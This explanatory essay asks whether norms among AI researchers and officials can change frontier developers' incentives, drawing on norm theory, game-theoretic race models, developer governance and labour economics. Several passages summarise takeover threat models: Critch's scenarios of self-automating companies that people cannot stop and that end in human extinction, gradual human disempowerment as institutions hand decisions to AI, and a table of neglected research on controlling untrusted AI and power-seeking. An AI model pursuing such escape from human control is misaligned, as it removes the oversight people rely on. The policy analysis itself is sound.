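# Whether changing the norms of individuals can change the incentives of AI developers and regulators

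## The question and the terms it needs

A small number of companies, called frontier developers or simply developers here, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their researchers and engineers disagree about how dangerous the work is, and government officials oversee parts of it. Some people hope to make AI development more careful by changing the conduct that these employees and officials expect of one another. They argue that if enough employees and officials come to regard reckless development as unacceptable, companies and agencies will act differently. Opponents answer that competition, capital and established procedure determine what companies and agencies do, so changing the views of the people inside them changes little.

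Both views appeared in a short exchange in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. One participant proposed that AI researchers should "frown upon" groups that build ever larger models with little regard for safety. The argument was mostly that changing a research culture costs little compared with doing research or lobbying governments, and that in a small field the culture can change well before a legislature passes anything.

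One commenter objected that companies buy tens of thousands of specialised chips because customers want what large models do, so anyone who frowns on the builders would have to frown on the customers too. The commenter added that culture shifts easily only where no outside incentive holds the old habits in place, and that the incentives here were very strong. A defender of the proposal conceded that disapproval could not cancel economic pressure but thought it could slow development. If 10% of researchers refused to work on extremely large language models, for example, companies would have fewer people to build them. The defender suggested that delaying advanced AI by five years might take refusals from perhaps 20% of researchers at the major AI companies, but called this a wild guess, and nobody in the exchange offered data for it.

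Another participant thought the whole approach hopeless. They argued that progress does not depend on a few gifted people, because neural networks with bad programming errors still tend to learn, only more slowly. If Google closed its AI laboratories, Meta would continue the work. If Meta's closed too, OpenAI would develop something, and after OpenAI, a Chinese firm such as Baidu would. The participant thought only a total freeze would delay the field by more than a couple of months.

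Much of this depends on how easily the people who refuse can be replaced. A refusal gains time if they are scarce, but very little if a company can hire substitutes or a rival finishes the same work a few weeks later. The exchange also used "frowning" for several things that can change separately: what researchers think, what they expect of each other, and what a company could lose.

### Belief, norm, incentive, institution

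A personal belief is what an individual thinks is true or right, whatever others think. A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. A safety norm is a norm about what level of risk is acceptable in building or releasing AI, and what to do when a system exceeds that level.

This use of "norm" follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account is central to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). On her account, people prefer to follow a norm only if they believe that enough others in their group follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. How many is "enough" varies from person to person. Someone may therefore be convinced that a practice is wrong and still go along with it because nobody else seems to be stopping.

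Psychologists have found only mixed evidence that people's own views of right and wrong predict what they do. Beliefs about what others think is right often predict behavior better, but those beliefs can be badly wrong. In interviews that Dawes published in 1972, every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Social scientists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not.

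Whether people follow a norm also depends on whether others can see them break it. Bicchieri and Chavez ran an experiment in 2010 in which one player proposed how to split $10 with another. The proposer could offer an even split, offer $2 and keep $8, or let a coin decide between those two. Most participants believed that most others considered both the even split and the coin fair. Proposers used the coin most when the other player would know they had used it. When the other player could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, the most common choice was to keep $8. The idea of fairness was the same in both conditions, but proposers had a better chance of getting away with ignoring it in the second. This was a laboratory game for small sums, but the point carries over to AI developers, who do much of their work on a new model out of outsiders' sight.

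An incentive is what a person or organisation gains or loses by making one choice rather than another. The choice might affect their money, but it might also earn them a colleague's contempt or cause an engineer to resign. A norm might become an incentive through consequences like these, though whether they ever grow large enough to matter to a company is an empirical question.

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and routines, such as a company's process for releasing a model or a regulatory agency. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that the rules last because each person has reason to follow them as long as others do (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers his view). Norms last for the same reason, but nobody has the authority to rewrite them, whereas a board can rewrite a release procedure at its next meeting.

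A recent case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how these terms differ. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Amodei may have held this belief for years before he put it on the public record in September.

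It did not bring a norm of slowing down, although Amodei wanted a general slowdown. Six weeks later Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it but would not slow down on its own, because it thinks the other measures have to apply across the industry.

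The incentive did not change either. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning that AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The company had also committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic had enough cash to pay that amount but not the rest, which gave it a strong reason to keep selling better models.

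Amodei would probably dispute this picture. On the day of the listing in November, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The promise is real, but it is narrower than the essay. It commits Anthropic to hold back a system that the company itself does not yet trust, but not to give up a year while its rivals carry on, and it requires no sacrifice until a system falls short.

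### Two games that developers might be playing

A company may decline to do alone what its own chief executive wants everyone to do. Game theorists have two standard explanations for this, and they lead to different remedies.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, each can be careful or reckless with its next model. Each would most like to be reckless while its rival is careful, because it then takes the market. Its second choice is for both to be careful, its third is for both to be reckless, and its last is to be careful alone. Being reckless wins the market if the rival is careful and at least avoids losing it if the rival is reckless. Both developers therefore choose recklessness and end up with an outcome they like less than both being careful. This can happen even if neither is malicious or ill-informed. Talking it over does not help much, because each would gain by breaking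 its promise.

An assurance game changes one preference, so that each developer likes mutual care best, even better than racing ahead alone, perhaps because its managers think a disaster would ruin them too. A developer that expects its rival to be careful will now be careful, but one that expects a reckless rival will still be reckless, because being careful alone remains the worst outcome. The game can therefore settle on either mutual care or mutual recklessness, depending on what the developers expect of each other.

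Bicchieri argues that a norm can turn the first kind of game into one with two resting points, like the second. Once people expect each other to cooperate, and expect blame if they don't, they no longer want to take advantage of someone who cooperates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this account describes a norm that already exists and does not explain how the expectations arise. A player may also be unsure whether the other side follows the norm, and must then decide how confident they need to be to cooperate, which depends on the stakes.

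Anthropic's refusal to slow down unilaterally is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would say it will slow down if everyone must, because it needs a rule that binds its rivals, but it would cheat if the rule weren't enforced. A company in an assurance game would say the same thing and mean it, and might slow down without a binding rule if it had good evidence that its rivals were doing so. Evaluators who work inside every developer could supply some of that evidence. Observers could distinguish the two games by watching what a developer does once its rivals have verifiably slowed down, but this is hard to do before any developer has slowed down.

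### Who decides at a developer, and who regulates it

AI developers are made up of executives, directors, investors and staff, but a game-theoretic model of two companies treats each company as a single player with one set of preferences. In practice, a norm that takes hold among the staff has to reach whoever makes the decision before it can change what the company does.

Executives run the company from day to day, including the training and release of models. A board of directors oversees them, and developers differ a good deal in who chooses it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board, in practice four of the seven directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points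 out, and has to work through the directors it elects. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Each co-founder, including Amodei, has one vote in deciding how to use that block, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and can replace them at any time, according to the company's own account in *Our structure*. The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, in its *November update*, interprets the terms as giving the Foundation the power to halt the release of a model. But when the structure took effect in October 2025, every Foundation director except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board,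 so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. He has only an observer's seat on the company's board. His appointment is one way a researcher's beliefs can influence an institution. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, which makes his beliefs unusually important.

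Buyers of Anthropic's public shares have fewer votes than their money might suggest and cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Anthropic warned them that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its public-benefit purpose. Delaware law requires the company to balance shareholders' returns against that purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Investors' influence comes from the company's need for capital. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic raised $26 billion in a private sale alongside its listing, from investors including the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and TSMC.

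Anthropic's employees receive a special class of share that lets them vote only on limited matters, though Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Otherwise, staff who want to influence a release must persuade the people with the votes or make a decision damaging for them. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading, so the people whose norms might restrain the company also gain when its share price rises.

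The United States has no single regulator for AI developers. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates what listed companies tell investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's new structure and obtained commitments from the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, evaluates frontier models, including for capabilities that could affect national security. Courts become involved when someone sues. A coalition of advocacy groups, for example, has sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Officials in these bodies have their own beliefs and norms, but they act within statutes and procedures that they mostly did not write.

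### The steps, and three positions on them

For a change in individuals' norms to change what developers and regulators do, safety norms first have to spread. That means more people have to worry about safety and also expect their colleagues to act on that worry. The spread then has to change what a developer gains or loses by being careful, for example through resignations or trouble in hiring. It also has to change what regulators do, and new rules could in turn change the developer's incentives. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. For example, nearly all researchers might share a norm that their employer can ignore without consequence.

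Some people put their hopes in staff. They argue that developers depend on people who are hard to replace, so a norm among those people changes what a developer can do without losing them. Others give a structure-first account, which explains institutions by competition, rules, money and roles before the beliefs of their members. They hold that a developer or agency will act much the same whoever works there. A third group takes a position between these two. They think private conviction achieves little by itself, and that norms work once they become expectations that rival developers share or rules that someone enforces.

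## The case that staff norms change what developers can afford

People who think staff can influence AI developers point to a shortage of skilled researchers. A developer with enough money can order more chips, but few people know how to train the largest models, and most of them could work somewhere else. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI developer DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around". He advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with what a company's work led to.

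Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, bases his account of staff power on this shortage. He uses a definition from labour economics, in which one side has bargaining power to the extent that it can impose losses on the other when they fail to agree, and can avoid or absorb its own. By that definition, a safety norm among staff can change what a company does even if no executive shares it, as long as the executives find that ignoring it leads to large losses.

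Staff norms can slow a developer even if they cost it less than it could earn by pressing ahead. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that economic incentives have a definite size and that other costs can slow a technology without stopping it. She complains that people who worry about AI tend to treat any economic incentive as irresistible. She lists technologies that she thinks would have been valuable but that people held back for safety or ethical reasons. For instance, countries with quite different cultures barely pursue human cloning, without any explicit agreement about it. Biologists working on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own research and then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

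The biologists are the closest parallel to AI staff, because they stopped their own work. But they did not have costs like Anthropic's to cover, and Grace presents her list as guesses about economic value.

### Refusing the work, or asking more for it

An engineer who thinks a project is reckless can refuse to work on it. The company then has to leave the job empty for a while or pay more to fill it, so the project takes longer or costs more.

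Belfield thought AI staff were well placed to put pressure on their employers by refusing work. The companies depend on highly skilled people and cannot operate with only a few of them. As evidence that such people were scarce, he cited a 2018 New York Times report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock. The products also need constant upkeep, so a company can't wait out a dispute by selling what it has in stock. Some staff also seemed willing to leave. In a small survey of British technology workers, 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

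These figures predate ChatGPT. Even then, estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and the staff's position is much weaker if the higher figure is right. Belfield also thought staff had less power because few technology workers belong to unions and many have signed non-disclosure agreements that discourage them from criticising an employer in public, even after they leave.

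Refusals become more common if other people start to think badly of those who stay. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2023) takes this idea furthest in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) He expects the pressure to start with the public, as people lose jobs to AI or come to fear it, and to reach researchers through their friends, parents and spouses. Unlike researchers in fields such as behaviour genetics, who have had decades to get used to hostility, AI researchers are used to admiration. They could also move to cybersecurity or video games and still have well-paid, interesting work. Miller therefore thinks most of them might leave if the admiration turned to disgust. He expects the disgust to spread to anyone who deals with a developer, so the company might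 also struggle to find investors, a bank or a landlord.

The stigma has to be extreme for this to work. Miller compares it to the stigma on white nationalists. A researcher who only gets awkward questions at dinner has far less reason to quit. Miller was also making a forecast about the next twenty years, not reporting something that had happened.

Employees who stay but demand more pay for work they disapprove of raise a company's expenses without delaying its work, and a large developer can probably afford that. If a company paid 5,000 technical staff $1 million a year each, and all of them demanded 10% more, it would pay an extra $500 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic has to pay within twelve months. Staff who want to change such a company's plans would therefore do better to delay its work than to demand more pay.

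### What workers give up for an employer they approve of

Economists have run field experiments on how an employer's good works change the pay that people will accept. None of the workers were AI researchers, but their choices involved real money.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. She recruited 500 American workers and kept the results of 434, after excluding those who seemed to have taken part twice or been inattentive. The company offered them one minute of image interpretation for up to 30 cents. First, 342 of the workers read one of four messages about the company's gifts to charity, while the other 92 read no such message. Each worker then stated which payments they would accept, and the company drew one at random. Workers who had asked for more than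 that amount did not get the job, so they had nothing to gain by overstating their minimum.

Workers who had read about the charity programme wanted 14.0 cents on average, and the others wanted 15.8 cents. This 11% difference was only marginally significant, so it could fairly easily be chance. Workers with a perfect approval rating from earlier jobs responded much more strongly. They normally wanted about 7 cents more than everyone else, but gave up about 6 cents of that when they learned of the charity programme. In a second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring on Elance, a site for longer freelance jobs. Applicants who learned about the start-up's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same work.

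For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List went further and founded their own data-entry firm. They advertised in 12 American cities, and more than 1,100 people showed interest. They randomly offered each person either $11 or $15 an hour, and randomly chose some of the letters to include four extra sentences explaining that the firm served charitable clients at cost. The higher wage raised the number of applications by about 32%, and the four sentences raised it by 24%. The four sentences also attracted better workers. Using a statistical model of the workers' behaviour, they estimated that people who had answered the charitable letter produced each unit of work for roughly 25% less than those who had answered the plain one.

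If AI researchers behave like this, a developer with a reputation for caution can hire better people for less money than one with a reputation for recklessness. Burbano's result for the best workers is especially encouraging because developers compete hardest for them.

Still, data entry is very different from frontier AI work. Both employers gave to charity, and neither asked workers to do anything that might hurt people. Workers who accept 2 cents less from a generous company might not demand much more pay from a dangerous one. Burbano's follow-up survey also suggested that workers took the charity programme as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. If so, they were acting mostly in their own interest. The applicants in both experiments were also responding to a short message, so a developer could earn the same goodwill by sounding careful in its job advertisements, unless its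 current staff told applicants otherwise.

### What staff can do without leaving

Executives never see many of the decisions that affect a model's safety. An engineer decides whether to rerun a test that gave an odd result, and a researcher decides which of two problems to work on next. Managers can't check all of these decisions. If the people making them share a safety norm, caution becomes easier for the company, because staff do some of it without being asked. A reckless plan becomes harder to carry out, because staff work on it slowly or keep finding problems with it.

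Hedblom and colleagues found that a cause can affect how hard people work when nobody is watching closely. They hired some of their applicants to record details from street photographs at home for ten days, for as many hours as they liked. On alternate days, a notice told the workers the client was a nonprofit helping underprivileged children and the firm was doing the work at cost. On the other days, the client was an ordinary business. The pay was the same throughout. People worked faster and idled less on the charity days, with no sign of lower accuracy.

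The effect can also hurt the company. Hedblom and colleagues also mention an experiment by List and Momeni, which found that an employer's social programme led some employees to misbehave at work. Perhaps those employees felt that working for a good company excused them. Staff who believe their AI developer is more careful than others could excuse their own misbehaviour in the same way.

Staff can also report misconduct to outsiders. A company considering a shortcut on safety or legal compliance has to weigh the savings against the expected cost of getting caught, which could include lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. A norm in favour of reporting misconduct raises the chance of getting caught. Miller argues that strong stigma would lead people to watch their colleagues, friends and relatives, so a ban on developing AGI would not need a vast surveillance system. Developers might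 then behave more like the players in Bicchieri and Chavez's experiment who knew the other side could see their choices.

How much exposure hurts a developer depends on who its customers are. Belfield contrasts Google, which needs the public to keep using its services, with Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on a few large clients and can more easily ignore bad publicity. By that reasoning, staff have more influence over a developer with a popular chatbot than over one that sells mainly to businesses and governments.

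Finally, the person who runs the company may hold the norm, whether they adopted it before or after taking charge. Staff then don't need to apply pressure, because the person making the decision already weighs the risk against going ahead. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories that the danger is "a massive deal" would slow development considerably, though she says she has little evidence for this.

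Grace describes a simple game that shows how a leader's view of the risk could matter. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, which uses one unit. If only one builds, it takes ten units from the other. So far this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both build. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units and no transfer takes place. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average, which is worse than the zero each gets if nobody builds. But if the other player is building anyway, a player loses six units on average by joining in and ten by holding back. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, which makes it an assurance game.

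With these payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile when the risk of disaster reaches 45%. The median AI researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, so the race would continue. But Grace made the payoffs up, and the threshold depends heavily on them. For a leader who puts the loss from disaster at 100 units rather than ten, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%, though that leader would still build if the rival did.

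Grace is wary of relying on good people in senior jobs. She argues that if advanced AI will pursue unacceptable goals whoever builds it, the feelings of the people who turn it on hardly matter, "so long as they still turn the machines on". She adds that the world is messier than her models and that she would still greatly value being in the room.

### Leaving or arguing from inside

The economist Albert Hirschman called a dissatisfied member's two responses exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means trying to change things from within. AI staff who share a safety norm often have to choose between them, and the most precise comparison of the two comes from research on investors and consumers.

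*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models a world in which companies harm outsiders, as a polluting factory does, and some people care about that harm. These people can exit, by selling their shares or boycotting the products, or they can use voice, which for shareholders includes voting on what the company does.

Shareholders can achieve more by voting than by selling. Suppose that cleaning up a factory would cost its owners $1 million and spare its neighbours $3 million of harm. An investor who owns a thousandth of the company would lose $1,000, while everyone else combined would gain a net $2 million or so. Even if she values a stranger's dollar only a hundredth as much as her own, that gain is worth about $20,000 to her, so she votes for the clean-up. If she sells her shares instead, someone who doesn't mind the pollution buys them, perhaps at a slightly lower price,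 and the factory keeps polluting.

Broccardo and colleagues show that if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible, voice leads to the best outcome for society, while exit does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, the others lose the vote and exit becomes more effective, though neither strategy generally leads to the best outcome. In an earlier version, *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), they add that individuals' incentives to join an exit do not match the good of society, so exit can leave things worse than if everyone had been selfish. They find that this mismatch disappears when diversified investors can use their voice.

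AI staff have more power than these investors through exit, but less through voice. A company barely notices who holds its shares, because one person's share is as good as another's, but it does notice when an experienced engineer leaves. Staff have less voice because they can vote on very little, even if they hold shares, as Anthropic's do. A petition from employees worries managers mainly because the people who signed it might leave, so an employee whom the company would happily lose has very little voice.

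Belfield also describes staff as a "veto player", someone whose agreement a change requires. He thinks managers and the American government may have expected to settle the military use of AI between themselves, until campaigns such as the one against Google's Project Maven brought staff into the negotiation. A veto blocks changes to what a company already does, so it is most useful against new kinds of work. It is less useful to staff who want to slow the training of larger and larger models, because frontier developers already train them and slowing down would be the change.

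### If someone less careful takes the job

When an engineer resigns over safety, the replacement will probably worry less about it. The company loses only the time it takes to fill the job and any difference in how well the two engineers do it. The resignation also removes someone who might have rerun an occasional test, reported a shortcut or eventually run the company. If the people with the strongest safety norms all leave, their departure weakens every other way that norms could influence the developer.

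The same objection applies to whole companies. Grace reports an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that criticism of AI developers will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, so reckless companies will win the race. She doesn't think this settles the matter. In one of her models, a player faces a rival that ignores safety entirely. The player does best by going as slowly as possible and putting everything into safety, even though this gives up an even chance of winning. This is because half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival, and a safer rival is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace says her models probably aren't very good.

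The usual argument for the influence of individual staff is that they are expensive to replace. A company has to find replacements, outbid their current employers and wait while they learn how its systems work. It also can't quickly increase the supply of researchers, since a doctorate in machine learning typically takes four years in Britain and six in the United States, according to Belfield. If Burbano's finding about the best workers holds for AI researchers, the first employees to leave may also be the hardest to replace.

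The reply is much stronger when many people share the norm, because the replacements refuse too. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to do frontier research and developers need 900 of them. If 50 refuse, developers spend a little longer recruiting and still fill every post. If 200 refuse, 100 posts stay empty whatever developers pay, until somebody trains more researchers or developers change the work enough to win back some of those who refused. The first few resignations may therefore achieve almost nothing even if later ones would achieve a lot, which makes it hard to persuade anyone to go first.

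Belfield expected the supply of qualified people to grow but did not know whether demand would keep up. He was also unsure whether newcomers would share the norms of a community whose older members had spent years at the same small conferences. University courses on AI ethics might help, but a larger profession might be less united.

He also warned that staff would lose some bargaining power if companies moved from research to more routine, less skilled work. Anthropic has since told investors that it needs AI systems to take over the work of improving AI. If it succeeds, it could replace a researcher who refuses by buying more computing power, and it would have much less reason to care what its remaining researchers think.

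## The case that competition decides regardless of what staff believe

Suppose researchers are still scarce and one developer's staff persuade it to test its next model for three extra months. During those months, a rival releases a similar model and wins some of the customers. Investors then prefer the rival, which buys more chips and hires more people. The careful company's executives may respond by relaxing their standards. If they refuse, the company shrinks, and the industry becomes less careful even though nobody has changed their mind. On a structure-first account, careful staff therefore end up at companies where their care has less effect.

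According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Governments face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

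### A race in which every team knows the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so a less capable team can win by dropping precautions.

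After that, only the winner's safety level matters. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

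Armstrong and colleagues look for the level of safety at which no team could do better by changing its own choice. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. There are *n* teams with enmity *e*, the maximum capability is *µ*, and every team chooses safety *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Beating a rival is worth *s × e* to it, so it gains *εse/µ*. But it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and it has made that win riskier, which costs it *ε/n*. The gain and the cost balance when

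*s = µ / (e × n)*

The risk of disaster is 1 minus this number, or zero if the formula gives a safety of 1 or more.

With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both chose complete safety, each would still have an even chance of winning, and there would be no risk. Suppose that only one team chooses complete safety, perhaps because its staff insist, and that its rival doesn't find out. The careful team then wins only if its capability exceeds the rival's by more than 0.5, so its chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%. The risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%.

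Every team in this model already knows exactly how dangerous its AI is, so warning them would change nothing. The risk depends on how many teams there are, what they know about each other's capabilities and how much they mind losing. With a maximum capability of 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
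|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, because a team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by making its win more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues found one case where extra teams can lower the risk. This can happen when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

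Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to drop precautions. Lower enmity reduces the risk, and for two teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving the enmity eliminates it.

Enmity is an attitude, so beliefs still matter even in this model. But worried staff usually try to spread the belief that AI is dangerous, which doesn't make their colleagues mind losing the race any less. Their colleagues may mind more, if they decide that only their own company can be trusted with the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between groups and nations, sharing discoveries, or merging projects. A structure-first critic could reply that much enmity is really financial. If the first developer to succeed takes the whole market, its rivals lose their business however friendly they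 feel.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In the model, the same teams compete from start to finish. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch instead describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever people or companies carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different moments, and anyone who wanders off hurries to catch up while the others keep going, so the group still gets there.

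Critch applies the idea to several stories about companies that automate themselves. In one story, software replaces managers first and engineers later, and in another the order is reversed. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but countries with looser rules attract those companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All the stories end with companies that people cannot stop and, eventually, human extinction. Competitive pressure keeps the process going, because anyone who refuses to automate falls behind and someone else takes the next step. Critch thinks developers' race to the bottom on safety standards works the same way.

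If he is right, a researcher who resigns or a company that closes is like the walker who wanders off. The participant in the 2022 LessWrong exchange who expected Meta, OpenAI and Baidu to carry on Google's work made much the same argument. But Critch invented his stories to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how strong the pressure on real developers is.

He also thinks that giving participants strong preferences against a bad outcome and reducing the competitive pressure on them are complementary, and "arguably necessary". He points out that persuading the whole group to skip the restaurant can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. For AI staff, this suggests trying to change what the whole industry expects before trying to make one company unusually careful.

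### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about companies, governments and culture. It argues that institutions have served people fairly well because they needed people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, and soldiers can refuse an order. Companies need workers, who can strike or look for a more decent employer.

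Institutions lose this reason to serve people if AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing decisions to AI systems, since a company that keeps strict human oversight will be slower than its rivals, and they expect states to face the same pressure from other states. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies and states that resist will lose their place to others that don't. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

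They also doubt that culture can restrain companies. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes. AI developers could do the same, and might weaken a safety norm because they would profit from it.

But if human judgement keeps institutions tied to human interests, as this argument assumes, then what staff believe matters now and will until AI replaces them. The argument is also a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who spread safety norms are often trying to interrupt that progress.

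### Safety research that pays

If incentives decide what developers do, they should also influence which kinds of safety research developers fund. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into eleven approaches, two of which had no papers. They also considered whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its AI more useful.

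| Approach | Papers | Main commercial considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's judgements) | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons internally) | 19 | Attracts technical recruits, but most customers won't notice |
| Robustness (behaving reliably in unusual situations) | 10 | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
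| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous properties) | 9 | Regulators increasingly require them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Limits on them could make AI less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Makes AI more dependable |
| Safety by design (finding safer alternatives to current methods) | 2 | Pays off late, if ever |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Could alarm the public and invite regulation |
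| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Hard to say which company is to blame for a failure |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | Little publicity value |

The four most popular approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting safety by design, model organisms and multi-agent safety, which together account for three of the papers. Human feedback is the clearest case of safety and profit coinciding. Researchers first developed its main technique for safety reasons, and it also made AI much better at responding to customers.

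Companies' research is far from a perfect match for their commercial incentives. Delaney and colleagues thought honest AI would be extremely valuable to companies, but found only three papers on it. They found 19 on interpretability, although its commercial benefits are mostly indirect. Anthropic wrote most of those 19, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than general corporate incentives. They also thought Anthropic might keep studying model organisms against its commercial interest. In both cases, the beliefs of people at one company may have changed its research.

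We can't tell from the study how much such beliefs matter overall. Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, partly because they thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew. Companies also keep some research unpublished, and the search missed relevant work by DeepMind on multi-agent safety. A company loses much less by publishing a paper than by delaying a product, so it might publish out of conviction and still refuse to delay.

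### If rivals are distant, trusted or penalised

Staff beliefs have the least influence on a competing developer's decisions when rivals are close, developers don't trust each other, and recklessness has no consequences unless it ends in disaster.

A developer with a long lead has room to be careful. When every team in the Armstrong model knows every other team's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can take every precaution and still win. But in practice the people in charge could use the lead for something other than safety, so their beliefs begin to matter. Long leads may also be rare. Axios reports that Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap with American ones.

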